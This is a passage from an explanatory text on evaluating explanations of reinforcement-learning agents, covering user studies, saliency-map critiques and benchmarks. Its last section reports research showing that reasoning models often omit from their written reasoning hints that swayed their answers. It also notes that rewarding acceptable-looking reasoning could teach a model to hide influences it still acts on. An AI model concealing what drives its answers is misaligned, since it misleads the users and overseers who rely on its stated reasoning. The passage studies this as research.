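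Both experiments are early work with agents that had only four possible actions. They show that explanations can help people understand such an agent, but not that the same methods would work for a robot with hundreds of possible movements.

### Measuring what people can do

Madumal and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. Participants found the causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the list of variables. They also predicted the agent's behavior better with the causal explanations, but did not rate them significantly higher for helping them understand, so the ratings for understanding alone would not have shown the improvement.

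In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings measure what users think of an explanation, not whether it works. Ratings may also depend on the question's wording and on who answers it. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure *actionability*, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. What to measure depends on the purpose, such as finding faults in an agent or working alongside it.

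| What people have to do | What researchers measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Share of correct answers | Reveals little about the agent's long-term plans |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Share of correct answers | Requires a separate agent for each goal |
| Say what would make the agent act differently | Whether the suggested change works | A counterfactual explanation may give the answer away |
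| Complete a task with the agent | The team's score | A team may do well without explanations |
| Avoid getting in the agent's way | Number of conflicts | Conflicts are hard to measure |

The definition of actionability is too broad on its own, because a false explanation can also change behaviour. The comforting story about the month's lending money, for example, led the refused applicant to reapply. Most of the proposed tests avoid this problem because they have right answers, which researchers can get from the agent itself. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, because people may not adopt a tool they dislike and a user who is confident but wrong may be worse off than one with no explanation.

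Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation of what it would do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive, while the fourth lost points for every moment it survived. They then showed 100 people a situation from the game with an explanation of what one agent would do, and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

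| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A forecast of its next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence stating its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence got almost the same rating as the video, but people who read it did little better than chance. Their "very confident" answers based on it were right only 21% of the time. People did better with the forecast mainly because of the agent whose goal was to die, the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy with the forecast averaged about 30%. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

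The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sentence and the saliency map, because their designers meant them to explain the next action, not a long-term goal. In terms of the working basis, the study changed their purpose. The study also lacked the no-explanation control group that Gyevnar and Towers recommend, so nobody knows how many goals people would have guessed correctly from the game screen alone. But the ratings are a problem whatever the explanations were for, because most participants were failing at the task without noticing.

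Researchers still use ratings. *ReShap* (2026) includes a test with right answers, in which participants work out an agent's action from a readable policy. But in its "trust calibration" task, participants watch clips of the original agent and its readable substitute, then rate how much they trust each one's decisions. These ratings measure trust, but to find out whether that trust is well calibrated, the researchers would also need to compare the ratings with how reliable each agent's decisions are.

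### Expert players and human teammates

More recent studies have used harder games. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) drew graphs of how the numbers of different units in a strategy game affected one another, such as more barracks leading to more soldiers. They asked eight experienced players to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers given with the graphs were correct, compared with four of the eight given with SHAP values and the chance to look back at earlier moments.

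If the graphs made no difference and all 16 answers were independent, a result this favourable to the graphs would occur about once in 26 attempts. The answers were not fully independent, because each player answered questions under both conditions. The researchers call the evidence exploratory. One player at first could not make sense of a graph in which two kinds of unit each reduced the other, and needed help with it.

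Explanations may be less useful to someone busy playing a game. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested this in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They had 38 people cook soup with a learned agent in the video game Overcooked. The agent chose a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and then carried it out. Some players read short on-screen announcements of the agent's current subtask, some heard the same announcements, and some got none.

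Players with announcements averaged 114 points and players without them averaged 125, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores rose faster from one session to the next with announcements, though this was not significant either. The study was too small to detect moderate effects, so the announcements may still have made a difference.

The clearest result was in how players rated their bond with the agent. Those who heard its announcements rated the bond 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that spoken announcements sound like promises. The agent chose its subtask again at every step, so it could announce one thing and then do another, and one player who read the messages noticed this. Only ten people heard the spoken version, and some players overlooked the written one, so the explanation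 is plausible but unproven.

Under the working basis, the announcements accurately described what the agent was choosing at that moment. But a teammate deciding where to stand needs to know what the agent will do over the next few seconds. The announcements did not reliably predict that, and the agent had no plan they could have described.

### Checking explanations against the agent

Even when people predict an agent well, the explanation may misdescribe how it works. Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft explanations combine a causal diagram supplied by the researchers with equations the system learned from the agent's games. The simplest version of these equations identified the agent's action about 95% of the time. But the diagram describes how actions affect the game, and the agent had learned without a model of the game. An explanation that it built depots in order to destroy more enemies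 may therefore be right about the effect of depots without describing anything the agent computed. Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs are meant to match the agent's behaviour in recorded games, not to recover its internal reasoning.

People can draw false conclusions from saliency maps, even though the maps come from the agent's own network. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

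Atrey and colleagues then tested claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the bricks sideways and found that the highlight grew fainter in some positions and stronger in others. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

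The researchers ran two more tests in Amidar, a maze game. The maps often highlighted the score displayed on the screen, so the researchers froze it, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the score stayed about as bright on the maps, so the highlight didn't show how the agent was using it. In the second test, the researchers found no substantial relationship between how close enemies were to the player and how brightly the maps highlighted them, although the maps had seemed to highlight nearby enemies more. Moving the enemies closer did not make them brighter either.

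Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They recommend stating each claim in a form that an experiment could refute, by naming what is highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow. Their results count more against the claims people base on the maps than against the maps themselves. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the maps are evidence, and "it aims at tunnels" is an interpretation of them. This agent may also have learned to use tunnels only in some places. The experiments covered two games and one type of agent, but the habit Atrey and colleagues criticise, interpreting saliency maps without testing the interpretations, has lasted. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the maps as mainly an exploratory tool in this field and identifies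 only two systematic quantitative studies of them.

Benchmarks are a faster check because they need no participants. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods that score each input's importance, using six games and five automatic measures. One measure sets the supposedly important inputs to zero and checks whether the agent's action changes. If the method picked the right inputs, it often should. Another measure adds a little random noise to the important inputs and records how much the agent's output moves. Others repeat these tests on the unimportant inputs, or check whether similar situations get similar explanations.

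The ranking depends on the measure. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers' own method, TabularSHAP, came first when they set important inputs to zero, but sixth out of seven when they added noise. Using zero may be part of the problem, because one input is the pole's angle, and an angle of zero means that the pole is upright. Setting the angle to zero therefore gives the agent false information instead of hiding the angle. Atrey and colleagues similarly object that saliency methods blur or mask parts of the screen, which can produce images that the game never would.

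TabularSHAP also explains a stand-in for the agent. It trains a set of decision trees to copy the agent's actions, then calculates SHAP values for the trees. Xiong and colleagues take its good scores as evidence that explaining an agent indirectly can work, but Rudin's objection to stand-ins still applies.

They left human tests out on purpose, partly because people may rate explanations highly for being persuasive. This is a fair concern about ratings, but it applies less to the tests that Gyevnar and Towers propose, in which a persuasive but false explanation would lead people to wrong answers. Automatic measures can't replace those tests, because a list of important inputs may be faithful and still mean nothing to the worker in the corridor. All five measures also examine one decision at a time, so they don't test whether an explanation is right about the consequences of the agent's action.

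### Agents that write out their reasoning

Some agents seem to explain themselves without a separate explanation method. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The state is the text so far, each action adds another piece of text, and the reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct. This encourages reasoning that leads to correct answers, but it doesn't directly encourage the model to describe accurately what influenced its answers.

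Suppose a loan officer gives such a model an applicant's file and asks for a recommendation. The file includes a note from a manager, who wrote, "I'd turn this one down." The model writes a paragraph about the applicant's debt and recommends refusal.

| Slot | The written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Target | The recommendation to refuse this applicant |
| Recipient | The loan officer, who can't inspect the network |
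| Context | A paragraph of plain English, available at once |
| Information | The steps the model wrote before answering |
| Purpose | Deciding whether to follow the recommendation |
| Truth | Unknown, because the note may have influenced the answer without appearing in the text |

A model's written reasoning fills most of the slots better than a saliency map or a reward table would. Truth is the difficult slot, and researchers test it much as the loan officer could. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer, and find the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. They then count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. When researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on models trained to reason, the hint was missing from the written reasoning more often than not. The rate varies a good deal with the model and the kind of hint.

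Suppose notes like the manager's sway 10 of every 100 recommendations, and the accompanying text mentions this in four of those ten cases. Of the 96 texts that don't mention a note, six accompany recommendations that a note swayed. When a text doesn't mention a note, the chance that one swayed the recommendation is therefore about 6%, compared with 10% overall, and that difference is too small to reassure an auditor.

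The best argument for calling the text an explanation is that the model sometimes can't reach its answer without it. If a model can't do a long calculation in one go, it has to write down intermediate results and use them. Researchers can check this by altering a written step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If it does, the text is part of the process that produced the answer, not a justification written afterwards. This argument is weaker for easy questions, where the model might reach the same answer whatever it wrote.

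Even when a model depends on its written reasoning, that reasoning can leave out other influences. It also doesn't explain why the model wrote those steps and not others, since an opaque network produced every word. Developers could make the omissions worse by rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable, because the model might learn to leave out whatever they object to and still act on it.

Whether the text explains the answer therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking a proof can follow each step and see whether the conclusion is justified, even if the model reached it another way. In ISO/IEC's terms, the text then serves as a justification. The loan officer can likewise check whether the applicant's debt is a good enough reason to refuse. But to find out whether the manager's note influenced the recommendation, she needs the model's actual rationale, and she would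 learn more by deleting the note and asking again than by reading the text.
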